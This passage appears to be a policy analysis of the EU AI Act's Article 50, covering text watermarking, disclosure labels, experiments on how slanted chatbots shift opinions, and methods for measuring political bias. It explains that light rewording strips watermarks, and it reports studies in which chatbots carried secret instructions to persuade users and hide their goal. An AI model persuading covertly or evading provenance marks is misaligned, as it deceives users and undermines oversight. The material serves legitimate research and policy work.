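A language model writes one token at a time, and at many points several continuations would be equally good. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026), Anthropic's system slightly influences which one the model picks, so that the choices form a statistical pattern. It uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed and released as open source. The text contains no hidden characters, and readers cannot see the pattern.

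A simplified scheme shows why length matters. Suppose a secret key divides the possible next tokens into a favoured half and an unfavoured half at every step. In ordinary text, about 50% of tokens will happen to be favoured. If the watermark raises this to 60%, a passage of 200 tokens will contain about 120 favoured ones instead of 100. Dividing the excess by the typical random variation gives:

(120 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2.8

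Fewer than one in 300 unmarked passages would reach such a score by chance. In a 50-token passage, the same watermark produces 30 favoured tokens instead of the 25 expected by chance, and the score falls to about 1.4. Roughly one in ten unmarked passages would score that high, so the score would be weak evidence that a text of that length is watermarked.

The watermark also depends on the model having several suitable words to choose from. According to Android Authority, Anthropic confirmed that its watermark is weaker in factual passages, where there are fewer alternatives. It is probably also weaker when a tool corrects a post and keeps most of the user's own words.

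*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's tests, the company's detector caught about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked ones. Changing a quarter of the words reduced the detection rate to 17%.

Even a 1% false-positive rate is a problem if marked texts are rare. If 100 out of 1,000 posts of this length carried the watermark, the detector would correctly flag about 80 and wrongly flag 9, so about nine out of ten flags would be right. If only 10 of the posts carried it, the detector would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 10.

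Rewording a biased text can also remove the watermark without removing the bias, because the watermark depends on the exact wording, while slant often depends on which arguments the text contains. Someone who replaces a quarter of the words in the wealth-tax summary will probably erase the watermark but leave the summary just as one-sided.

Anthropic's text watermarking is broader than OpenAI's. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic marks text from its newer models worldwide and says the mark survives copying and light editing. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users cannot turn it off. In October, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) described text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations". Rijo reported that OpenAI would start marking ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks,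 but that developers who use its models through their own software could choose whether to have text marked.

### What "detection" means

In Article 50, detection means finding out whether an AI generated or altered some content, not whether that content is biased, inaccurate or manipulative.

A text detector normally recognises only one company's watermark. Android Authority quotes Anthropic as saying that its key can be used to answer only one question: "What is the likelihood this was partly written by Claude?" A negative result does not prove that a person wrote the text, since another company's model may have written it or someone may have removed the watermark by editing. The Code requires signatories to make their detection tools work together by 2 February 2027. That should make it easier to check a text for several companies' watermarks, but each check will still give only the likelihood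 that a particular company's model wrote part of the text.

A positive result from a detector does not show whether the text is accurate, what instructions the model received or which way the text leans. If one model wrote both a fair and a one-sided summary of the wealth-tax debate, the detector would return the same kind of result for each.

Under the Code, providers may report how much of a text an AI produced and which parts, as well as whether AI was used. The Code also encourages them to record in the metadata what kind of change a system made, such as removing an object from a photograph. A similar note for text, such as one recording that a tool had changed the tone, would be useful to readers in Case B. But this is optional, and a plain-text social media post cannot carry metadata.

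Most readers may be unable to use the detectors, even though Article 50 is supposed to help them judge how far to trust what they read. The European Commission normally expects free public access, but the Code lets providers restrict detectors for plain text to verified experts, including authorities, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, until the technology becomes more reliable. OpenAI has started with researchers. Caution is justified because a false result could lead a teacher to accuse an honest student of cheating.

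Marks could still help with bias indirectly. A researcher with access to detectors could find AI-written texts in a large collection of news articles and then examine their slant by other means. Developers could also exclude marked text from their training data, which would make slant less likely to spread from one model to another.

### Labelling text on matters of public interest

Of the three duties, only Article 50(4) requires a visible notice for readers of a published text. It applies to deployers, such as a company or public body that uses AI to write for its website, if they publish AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest.

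The European Commission interprets most of these terms broadly. Text counts as published if a fairly large and indefinite number of people can read it, even behind a paywall. Informing the public includes communicating opinions as well as facts. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health and the environment, and can be local. An AI-generated summary of an article about a town council's decision qualifies if it appears on a newspaper's website.

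The Code's second section requires the label to display the letters "AI" and, for text, to appear somewhere clear, such as near the headline. The EU provides free icons that distinguish "generated" from "modified" content. Deployers are encouraged, but not required, to add details of what the AI modified.

Article 50(4) does not require a label on a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it, because the summary has not been published. This leaves a large gap for communication bias. A newspaper that posts one AI-written summary of the wealth-tax debate without reviewing it must label it, but a chatbot can give a hundred thousand people similar summaries in separate conversations with no label. Those users should at least have been told that they are talking to an AI.

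A deployer can also omit the label if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge, examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spell-check or a quick approval is not enough. The exception no longer applies if an AI substantively changes the text after the editor has approved it.

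This exception has a sound basis. A newspaper that takes responsibility for an article is accountable for its slant, whichever tools its staff used, and the law should not interfere in how editors work. But the required fact-check would not catch communication bias. An editor might confirm all four arguments in the wealth-tax summary, find nothing wrong with the sentence about critics, and publish the summary without a label. Readers would not know that a model had chosen the arguments.

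Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a review took place. Under the Code, established media can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories must have a review policy and name the person responsible, but need not keep a record of each review.

### Knowing the origin and knowing the slant

Article 50 is best suited to deception about who or what is speaking. If a campaign runs hundreds of AI accounts that pose as local residents, the main deception is that the accounts belong to residents, and disclosing that they are AI removes it. Disclosure also helps against scams in which a chatbot pretends to be a relative.

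Slanted answers are different because users often know that an AI wrote them. Readers can allow for a newspaper's political position if they know what it is. To do the same with a chatbot, they would need to know which way it leans and on which subjects. A notice above every answer may change how much they trust the chatbot in general, but it cannot help them tell which answers are slanted. Experiments are needed to test whether such notices still weaken the influence of biased text.

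The Code acknowledges this limit in its section on labels, which states that disclosure is "not aimed at" informing people about the trustworthiness of content, only about its artificial origin or the AI's role in altering it. This choice is defensible because no label could reliably measure trustworthiness, but it means that the aim of calibrating trust goes well beyond what the duties can achieve.

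### Case A and Case B

| Duty | Case A: voting advice | Case B: "improve my post" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | Applies | Doubtful, and would not reach readers of the post |
| Mark the output | Applies, though the Code requires no watermark below 200 tokens | Depends on whether the tool changed the meaning; same 200-token threshold |
| Label published text | Does not apply, because only the voter sees the answer | Does not apply to a private user |

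In Case A, the company can comply fully with Article 50 without correcting the chatbot's bias. The voter sees a notice at the start of the chat, and the recommendation carries a watermark if it is long enough. Neither reveals that the chatbot recommends the same two parties too often. The watermark is especially unhelpful to this voter, who already knows that a chatbot wrote the answer.

In Case B, it is unclear whether pressing a button and receiving a new version of a post counts as interacting with an AI. The tool responds to the user, but it also resembles auto-completion and translation, which the Commission excludes. Even if it does count, only the person who pressed the button would see the notice, not the neighbours who read the softened posts.

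The neighbours would not see a label either, because the person posting acts privately and the platform only distributes the post. This could change if a residents' association or a local politician used the button for professional purposes. Because the flats are a matter of local public interest, the association or politician would have to label a post that the AI had altered, unless they had properly reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility.

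The platform, as the provider of the tool, is still responsible for marking. Softening the post changed its meaning, so the exception for editing should not apply. The post also remains within Article 50(2) in principle, because the Commission's exemption for short output covers only much shorter items, such as single words and captions. However, its three sentences fall far short of 200 tokens, so a platform that followed the Code would leave it without a watermark.

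The platform must mark a longer post if the tool has changed its meaning, but it can find that out only by comparing the versions before and after, which nobody at the platform has done. The platform designed the tool to improve people's prose, so it assumes the changes are minor and relies on the exception. Outside researchers cannot tell which posts went through the tool unless they are marked, and they would also need the original versions to measure how far the opinions moved. Tsirtsis and colleagues could measure such shifts in their experiments because they had both versions.

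The platform could avoid this circularity by marking everything the tool produces, including posts in which it corrected only a comma. Some providers may already do this. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude only to tidy up their own text could find an AI signature on it. Researchers could then find the longer posts that had passed through the tool. But the mark would not show whether the tool had corrected a comma or reversed an opinion, and the platform would still not have checked whether its tool changes what people say.

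## How far biased AI text moves opinion, and whether a label weakens it

Article 50 lets people know that a text comes from an AI. This protects them from a slant in the text only if knowing changes how they respond to it. Researchers have tested whether it does, and how far slanted AI text changes opinions.

In most of the experiments, participants rate their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot or read something it wrote, and then rate the statement again. The researchers usually compare them with people who saw neutral or unrelated material, and report the difference in points. The chatbot's instructions matter a great deal, because results for a model told to change people's minds do not automatically apply to one that summarises a debate a little unfairly.

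### Models with orders to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected almost 77,000 responses from UK adults who discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, in the average condition, moved people 9.4 points towards that position. People who had initially disagreed moved 15.2 points.

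The models persuaded best by supplying facts and evidence, rather than by telling stories or appealing to moral values. Each additional checkable claim went with a shift of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Telling one model to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive. Persuasion of this kind therefore does not depend on falsehood, so an accurate but one-sided text like the wealth-tax summary could work in a similar way.

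*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with debating champions and professional canvassers. The models moved people's opinions by about 14 points, 4.6 more than the debaters did and 5.9 more than the canvassers did. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI. The models lost their lead over specially coached debaters when the researchers limited the models to human typing speed and short messages, which suggests that the lead came from the amount of information the models provided.

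Opinions about well-known politicians seem harder to change. In an experiment that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, people who preferred the other candidate moved about two to four points towards the one the chatbot supported. The chatbot had little effect on people who already preferred its candidate. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

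Argyle and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also measured fairly small shifts of 2.5 to 4 points. They found no clear evidence that a conversation or a tailored message persuaded people more than a single generic message. This conflicts with Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than a 200-word message from the same model.

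All these models argued for one side as well as they could. An ordinary chatbot rarely does that unless asked, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for Case A.

### Chatbots with a hidden lean

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without telling them it might be biased. In one task, participants used it to learn about obscure political topics. In another, they played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans.

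The mayors shifted their budgets towards the chatbot's politics, even when these clashed with their own. Democrats with a conservative chatbot took an average of 5.7 percentage points of the budget away from education and gave 5.5 more to veterans. Republicans with a liberal chatbot took 6.6 points from public safety and gave 5.0 more to education. The results for opinions were less uniform. On topics that liberals tend to support, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, which moved members of both parties in a liberal direction.

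The slanted and neutral chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques but framed the subject differently. The conservative one, for instance, talked more about security. This framing resembles communication bias, but it was much more slanted than a company is likely to produce by accident. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* quotes one of the hidden instructions: "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat." Fisher and colleagues tested only one model, GPT-3.5, and measured opinions only immediately after the conversation.

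In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) studied bias that was closer to accidental. They asked GPT-4o to summarise the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968, without telling it to favour either side. Then 1,912 Americans read summaries from either GPT-4o or Wikipedia and answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

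Readers of GPT-4o's ordinary summaries gave answers that were 0.1 points more liberal on a five-point scale, equivalent to 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers deliberately gave the summaries a liberal framing, the difference was about twice as large, at 0.21 points. All the summaries were factually accurate.

This is probably the most relevant result for ordinary chatbot use, but it has two weaknesses. The effect of the ordinary summaries was not statistically significant when liberals, moderates and conservatives were analysed separately. Wikipedia is also not a perfectly neutral baseline, so the experiment measured the gap between GPT-4o and Wikipedia rather than GPT-4o's distance from neutrality.

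*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that AI summaries on a mock search page shifted people's attitudes on debated subjects such as raw milk. The effect was stronger among people who knew little about the subject or trusted AI more.

A slanted chatbot can backfire, strengthening the view it is meant to weaken. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that differed only in the values they appealed to and observed some backfire among its 336 participants.

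### Writing with a slanted assistant

An AI can also influence people while they write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they shared its opinion.

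Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the experiments involved more than 2,500 people and covered subjects such as the death penalty, fracking and voting rights. Participants' views moved towards the positions favoured in an AI assistant's suggested sentence completions. *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, puts the shift at about 0.5 points on a 1-to-5 scale, even for people who did not accept the suggestions. Most participants found the suggestions reasonable and did not notice the bias.

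Half a point on that scale equals 12.5 points out of 100, about as far as a conversation with a model that is trying hard to persuade moves people. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. People who write with AI evaluate and elaborate on its suggestions instead of searching their own memory for ideas. Someone who would have started a post about social media with a family story may start by considering a suggested sentence about online bullying.

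In both sets of experiments, the researchers deliberately slanted the assistant, so an accidental slant could have a smaller effect. The tool in Case B also works differently, because it rewrites a post after the user has decided what to say. It may therefore influence the user's views less, while still changing what the neighbours read.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the subject, and people usually dealt with it only once. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people mostly use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's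 view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot moved people's attitudes to basic income by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). That is about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and only just distinguishable from zero. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

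The hidden instructions rarely had a chance to work. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned. If the entire effect came from the other 60%, it was still small for them:

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations

This is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change public opinion on whatever subject it chooses. It is weaker evidence about a chatbot that slants all its political answers, because users ask it about politics directly, as the voter in Case A does when asking which party to choose.

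A side experiment by Velez and colleagues fits Case A better. Before the main test, they asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The difference between GPT-4o's and Wikipedia's summaries was similar, at 0.14. About 0.15 standard deviations is therefore a reasonable guess for the effect of one slanted answer on a subject the user is already looking at, though it relies on only two experiments.

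The next table converts the five-point scales to a range of 0 to 100. The questions and comparison groups differed, so only large gaps between the figures are meaningful.

| Experiment | What people did | Average shift (points out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Talked to a model told to persuade them | 9.4 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | The same, with newer models | About 14 |
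| Lin and colleagues | Talked to a chatbot that backed the other presidential candidate | About 2 to 4 |
| Velez and colleagues | Had one openly persuasive conversation | About 12 |
| Velez and colleagues | Used a chatbot with hidden instructions for eight weeks | About 1 |
| Shu and colleagues | Read ordinary AI summaries instead of Wikipedia | 2.5 |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Wrote with a slanted assistant | About 12.5 |

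### What a few points mean

For one person, a shift of three points is close to nothing. Someone whose support for a policy rises from 60 to 63 still supports it, and would probably not notice the change. (An average can hide larger changes, since a three-point average could also mean that one person in ten moved by 30 points and nobody else moved at all.)

In an electorate, the people near the middle matter most. Suppose that 10 million people vote in a referendum, that their support is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that everyone above 50 votes yes. One voter in five uses a chatbot that moves its users up by three points. The users who started between 47 and 50 now vote yes:

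2,000,000 × 3% = 60,000 people

Each of them moves a vote from one side to the other, so the gap between the sides changes by 120,000 votes, or 1.2 percentage points. That would reverse a result of 50.5% to 49.5%, but not one of 52% to 48%. If only 1% of users switched, as in the hypothetical vote after eight weeks of hidden persuasion, the gap would change by 0.4 points.

This calculation assumes that the chatbot moves everyone in the same direction. If several popular chatbots leaned in different directions, their effects would partly cancel. If they all leaned the same way, the concern would be greater, though the effect on any one voter would still be far smaller than the significant harm that Article 5 requires.

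### Reasons to expect less in practice

The effects fade. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In their later experiments, an initial effect of 12.9 points had fallen to 1.9 when they contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months. An effect from the summer before an election will mostly have gone by polling day, but the voter in Case A asks for advice only three weeks before the election.

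Regular use might renew the effect. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), a researcher from the history experiment calls the effects modest but suggests they could build up. Velez and colleagues saw no sign of a build-up in their weekly surveys, but their participants encountered basic income in only two or three conversations on average, so the experiment was not a demanding test of repeated exposure.

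The settings are also artificial. Participants received money to take part, and many discussed subjects on which few people have firm opinions. Conversations in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues lasted a median of 14 minutes, a long time to discuss public policy with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that for mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

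Finally, experimenters assign a chatbot to each participant, whereas in ordinary life people who dislike a chatbot's politics can use a different one. Velez and colleagues argue that this limits how much a company can bias its chatbot, because users may notice that it keeps raising a subject and leave. But choice protects people only against a slant they notice. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, only 54% of the people with a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, even though it was crude.

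### Labels that identify the AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, others were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages increased support by 9.74 points on average, and the labels did not significantly change this effect. Compared with no label, the AI label changed it by 0.11 points, with a margin of error of just under two points.

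*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a notice modelled on Article 50 in live conversations. In the week before the article took effect, 1,500 adults in the UK talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, almost all of whom remembered the label.

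One explanation is that people learned nothing new from the label. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, including those who had seen no notice. But this can't be the whole explanation. In the experiment with written messages, only 31% of the people who read GPT-4o's message without a label thought an AI had written it. Readers did learn something from the AI label there, yet it did not make them harder to persuade. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that factual, logical arguments may be credible whoever writes them.

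Some evidence suggests that labels make AI text less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI rather than a human. In another, people liked vaccine messages less if they thought an AI had written them. But such judgements are a poor measure of attitude change, because people can rate a message lower and still move towards its position. Gallegos and colleagues measured attitudes and found that older participants reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

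Labels may be more useful where people have no other clue to a text's origin, such as in a social media feed, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test this. Labels can also serve purposes other than weakening persuasion, such as helping people decide what to read.

### Disclosing bias or purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group both the AI label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. These participants also argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and favoured tougher penalties for the campaign behind it.

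This is the best result for disclosure so far, but it comes from one model and from issues that the researchers chose because people were easy to persuade on them. The effect might weaken once people get used to such notices. The notice also depends on the company telling the truth about its instructions, which Article 50 does not require anyone to disclose.

General warnings have been less effective. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the writing assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but both groups' views still shifted, according to Digital Watch. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for chatbots that flatter their users. Warnings about the flattery slightly reduced trust in the chatbot but had little effect on its influence, and a plain AI label had no significant effect on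 either.

Even people who notice the bias may not be protected from it. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in how much a biased chatbot influenced people who recognised its bias and people who didn't, though the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people were somewhat less affected in a few of the comparisons. This is weak evidence that education would help, because these participants may also differ from others in many other ways.

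The successful notice may have worked because it told people which position the chatbot would defend and how, so they knew what to argue against. In Case A, the company could not write such a notice, because the chatbot has no instruction to favour the two parties. The company could tell voters which way the chatbot leans, but it would first have to measure the lean.

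## How subtle bias in outputs is measured

Researchers measure a model's bias by collecting many of its answers and comparing them with, for example, a party's programme, the answer to an opposite request or the text a user started with. They mostly use four methods, each of which can miss a bias that another would find.

| Method | What researchers compare | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
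| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questionnaire | The model's answers with positions on a political scale | Opinions the model states when asked | Slant in summaries, advice and edits |
| Paired prompts | Answers to matching requests from opposing sides | Unequal effort, evidence or willingness to help | A lean that appears only in answers to neutral requests |
| Before-and-after comparison | A person's text with the model's edited version | Changes to the opinions people express | Slant in text the model writes from scratch |
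| Audit of a product | The finished product's output with an outside yardstick | Effects of instructions, web search and memory | The cause, unless auditors can change the settings |

### Questionnaires

The simplest method is to have the model answer a survey as a person would. A popular one is the Political Compass Test, a website with 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". The respondent marks each statement "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website turns the answers into two scores, one from left to right on economics and one from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions.

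Researchers can also measure bias with questions from a real election. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave popular models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, a questionnaire that the Danish news outlet Altinget wrote for candidates in the 2022 general election. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), the most popular chatbots all tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for.

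*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known objection to questionnaires. Of the 12 earlier studies it found that had given language models the Political Compass Test, 10 had pushed the models to pick one of the four options. Röttger and colleagues instead let ten models answer freely. Even the most compliant model picked no option for about a quarter of the statements, and three of the four GPT models never picked one. In a sample of 100 answers that picked no option, 63 argued for both sides.

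Some models took a side only when the researchers insisted or added that the user would otherwise lose their job. The two versions of GPT-4 almost never did, even then. If a model takes a side only under this kind of pressure, its choice is poor evidence of how it answers ordinary users.

Small changes in wording also affected the results. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion of the statements instead of asking how it "perceives" them, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. This shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's chart for the 2020 election. Across ten wordings of the same request, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements. But it stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart every time, so the test measured the direction of its lean more reliably than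 the size.

These models are long out of date, but the objection to the format still applies, because few people ask a chatbot to choose from fixed answers. Röttger and colleagues recommend tests that resemble a particular use, and conclusions limited to that use. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless uses the Political Compass Test, arguing that it allows consistent large-scale comparisons and that models lean in the same direction on other questionnaires. It concedes that fixed options cannot capture open-ended reasoning. This is a reasonable defence for ranking models, but nobody can tell from a ranking how a chatbot will summarise the debate on a wealth tax.

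### Paired prompts and the companies' own tests

Researchers use paired prompts to test whether a model treats opposing sides of an issue equally. For example, they might request one persuasive essay for a wealth tax and another against it. If the model writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, it has treated them unequally, regardless of what opinions it would give in a questionnaire.

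Anthropic automated this method in November 2025. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, covering tasks from essays to jokes. One of the company's own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers on three criteria:

- **Even-handedness:** whether both answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether an answer acknowledges counterarguments.
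- **Refusals:** whether the model declines to help.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The differences among the top four are too small to matter. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their standing instructions but GPT-5 and Gemini without any. It found that such instructions can appreciably change the result, so GPT-5's lower score is hard to interpret.

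A month earlier, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) had described a different test. It contains about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI's models stayed close to objective on neutral questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones, with the most bias on charged liberal questions.

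The companies don't count quite the same things as bias.

| Behaviour | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covering one side more fully | Bias, unless the user asked for one side | Bias, if the two answers in a pair differ |
| Leaving out counterarguments | Bias, unless the user asked for one side | Lowers a separate score |
| Presenting a political opinion as the model's own | Bias | No separate score |
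| Amplifying the user's own slant | Bias | No separate score |
| Dismissing the user's view | Bias | No separate score |
| Refusing to answer | Bias, if there is no valid reason | Raises the refusal rate |

If a user asks for a persuasive essay, OpenAI's definition allows one without caveats, but the same essay would lower a model's score for opposing perspectives in Anthropic's test. Refusals are even harder to score, because both companies treat unnecessary ones as a fault, while the Dutch data protection authority wants chatbots to stop giving voting advice altogether. OpenAI's exception for valid reasons might cover refusals to give voting advice, but a refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model was being cautious or evasive.

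Anthropic's pairs could miss the slant in the wealth-tax summary, because a model may write equally good essays for each side on request and still give one side more space when a user asks for a neutral summary. OpenAI's test is better suited to this problem because it includes neutral questions and penalises answers that selectively emphasise one perspective. But its grader scores answers individually, so a slight preference for one side's vocabulary might be visible only across thousands of answers.

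OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all answers showed signs of political bias. That total includes answers about recipes and computer code. If one answer in 200 were political, 0.01% of all answers would equal 2% of the political ones. The test based on the question set excluded answers that relied on web search, which a chatbot would normally use to find out about a current election campaign.

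Both tests focused on the United States. OpenAI reported early signs that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, while Anthropic said it had not assessed performance in international contexts. Neither result is much evidence of how a chatbot treats a dozen parties in a European parliament.

### Comparing a text before and after editing

When a user asks only for better prose, the model should not contribute any opinion of its own, so the user's original text provides a natural baseline. Tsirtsis and colleagues used this baseline to test nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. They proceeded in four steps:

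1. They took posts from Twitter and single-sentence arguments from other websites, already labelled as for or against something. The 13 topics ranged from abortion and nuclear energy to school uniforms.
2. They asked each model to improve the posts, or to turn the arguments into posts, and told it to keep the user's voice and meaning. They used three wordings of each request and collected five answers to each.
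3. They scored the opinion in every original and edited text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using five classifiers. These are programs that compare a text with the average of human texts on each side.
4. They subtracted the original score from the edited score. A positive result means that the model moved the text towards "in favour".

In one example, a sarcastic post suggested that wanting a better world for everyone must make the writer ugly, and ended with the hashtag "feminist". A Llama model turned it into a proud declaration of support for equality, which raised the score from 0.704 to 0.965. The bias for this post is the difference, 0.261.

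A difference in a single post's score may only mean that the model made a vague post clearer, so the researchers averaged over texts from both sides. Suppose a tool moves a supportive post from 0.70 to 0.60 and a critical one from 0.30 to 0.40. It has softened both equally, so the average bias is zero. If it leaves the supportive post unchanged but still softens the critical one, the average is +0.05. In Case B, an auditor would therefore have to check both posts that support the flats and posts that oppose them.

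Gemma 3 12B introduced a statistically significant bias on all six topics in the Twitter collection. It moved posts towards "in favour" on abortion, feminism, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and towards "against" on atheism. Since it favoured both Clinton and Trump, a simple left-right lean can't explain the whole pattern. A general preference for positive language might explain part of it. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, though the bias was not significant for a few combinations of model and topic.

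The main analysis excluded edits that reversed a post's position, because users would be unlikely to post them. Such reversals were common on some topics. According to the classifiers, Gemma 3 12B turned 61% of posts against feminism into posts in favour, but reversed fewer than 1% of supportive posts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 19% and 1%. When a Ministral model edited a post that called climate change a hoax, its version included a hashtag demanding climate action. Including the reversals did not change the overall pattern.

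Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked each model to write a statement about each topic and scored the opinion in it. The correlation between these stated opinions and the bias in edits was 0.41, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect positive one. A model's stated opinions therefore account for only about a sixth of the variation in its editing bias (0.41² ≈ 0.17).

Atheism was the clearest exception. The models' direct answers about it were favourable, but their edits tended to make posts about it less favourable. This is stronger evidence against using questionnaires to assess editing tools than the instability Röttger and colleagues found, because even a perfectly stable questionnaire would have predicted the wrong direction.

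### How a small slant might spread

An edited post also influences the people who read it, and they may then write posts of their own. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled this process by adding an AI to the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a standard mathematical description of how people in a network influence each other. Opinions again run from 0 to 1. The AI changes each opinion slightly before others see it:

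opinion that others see = m × real opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Here, ν (the Greek letter nu) is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged. The closer m is to 1, the less the AI alters the others. At each step, everyone then updates their opinion:

new opinion = λ × initial opinion + (1 − λ) × weighted average of the opinions they see

The letter λ (lambda) stands for stubbornness. At 1, people would never change their minds, and at 0 they would adopt the average opinion around them.

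Suppose that the average opinion is 0.5, λ is 0.3, m is 0.9 and the AI's neutral point is 0.8. If the AI edits everyone's posts once, it moves the average expressed opinion by:

(1 − 0.9) × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.03

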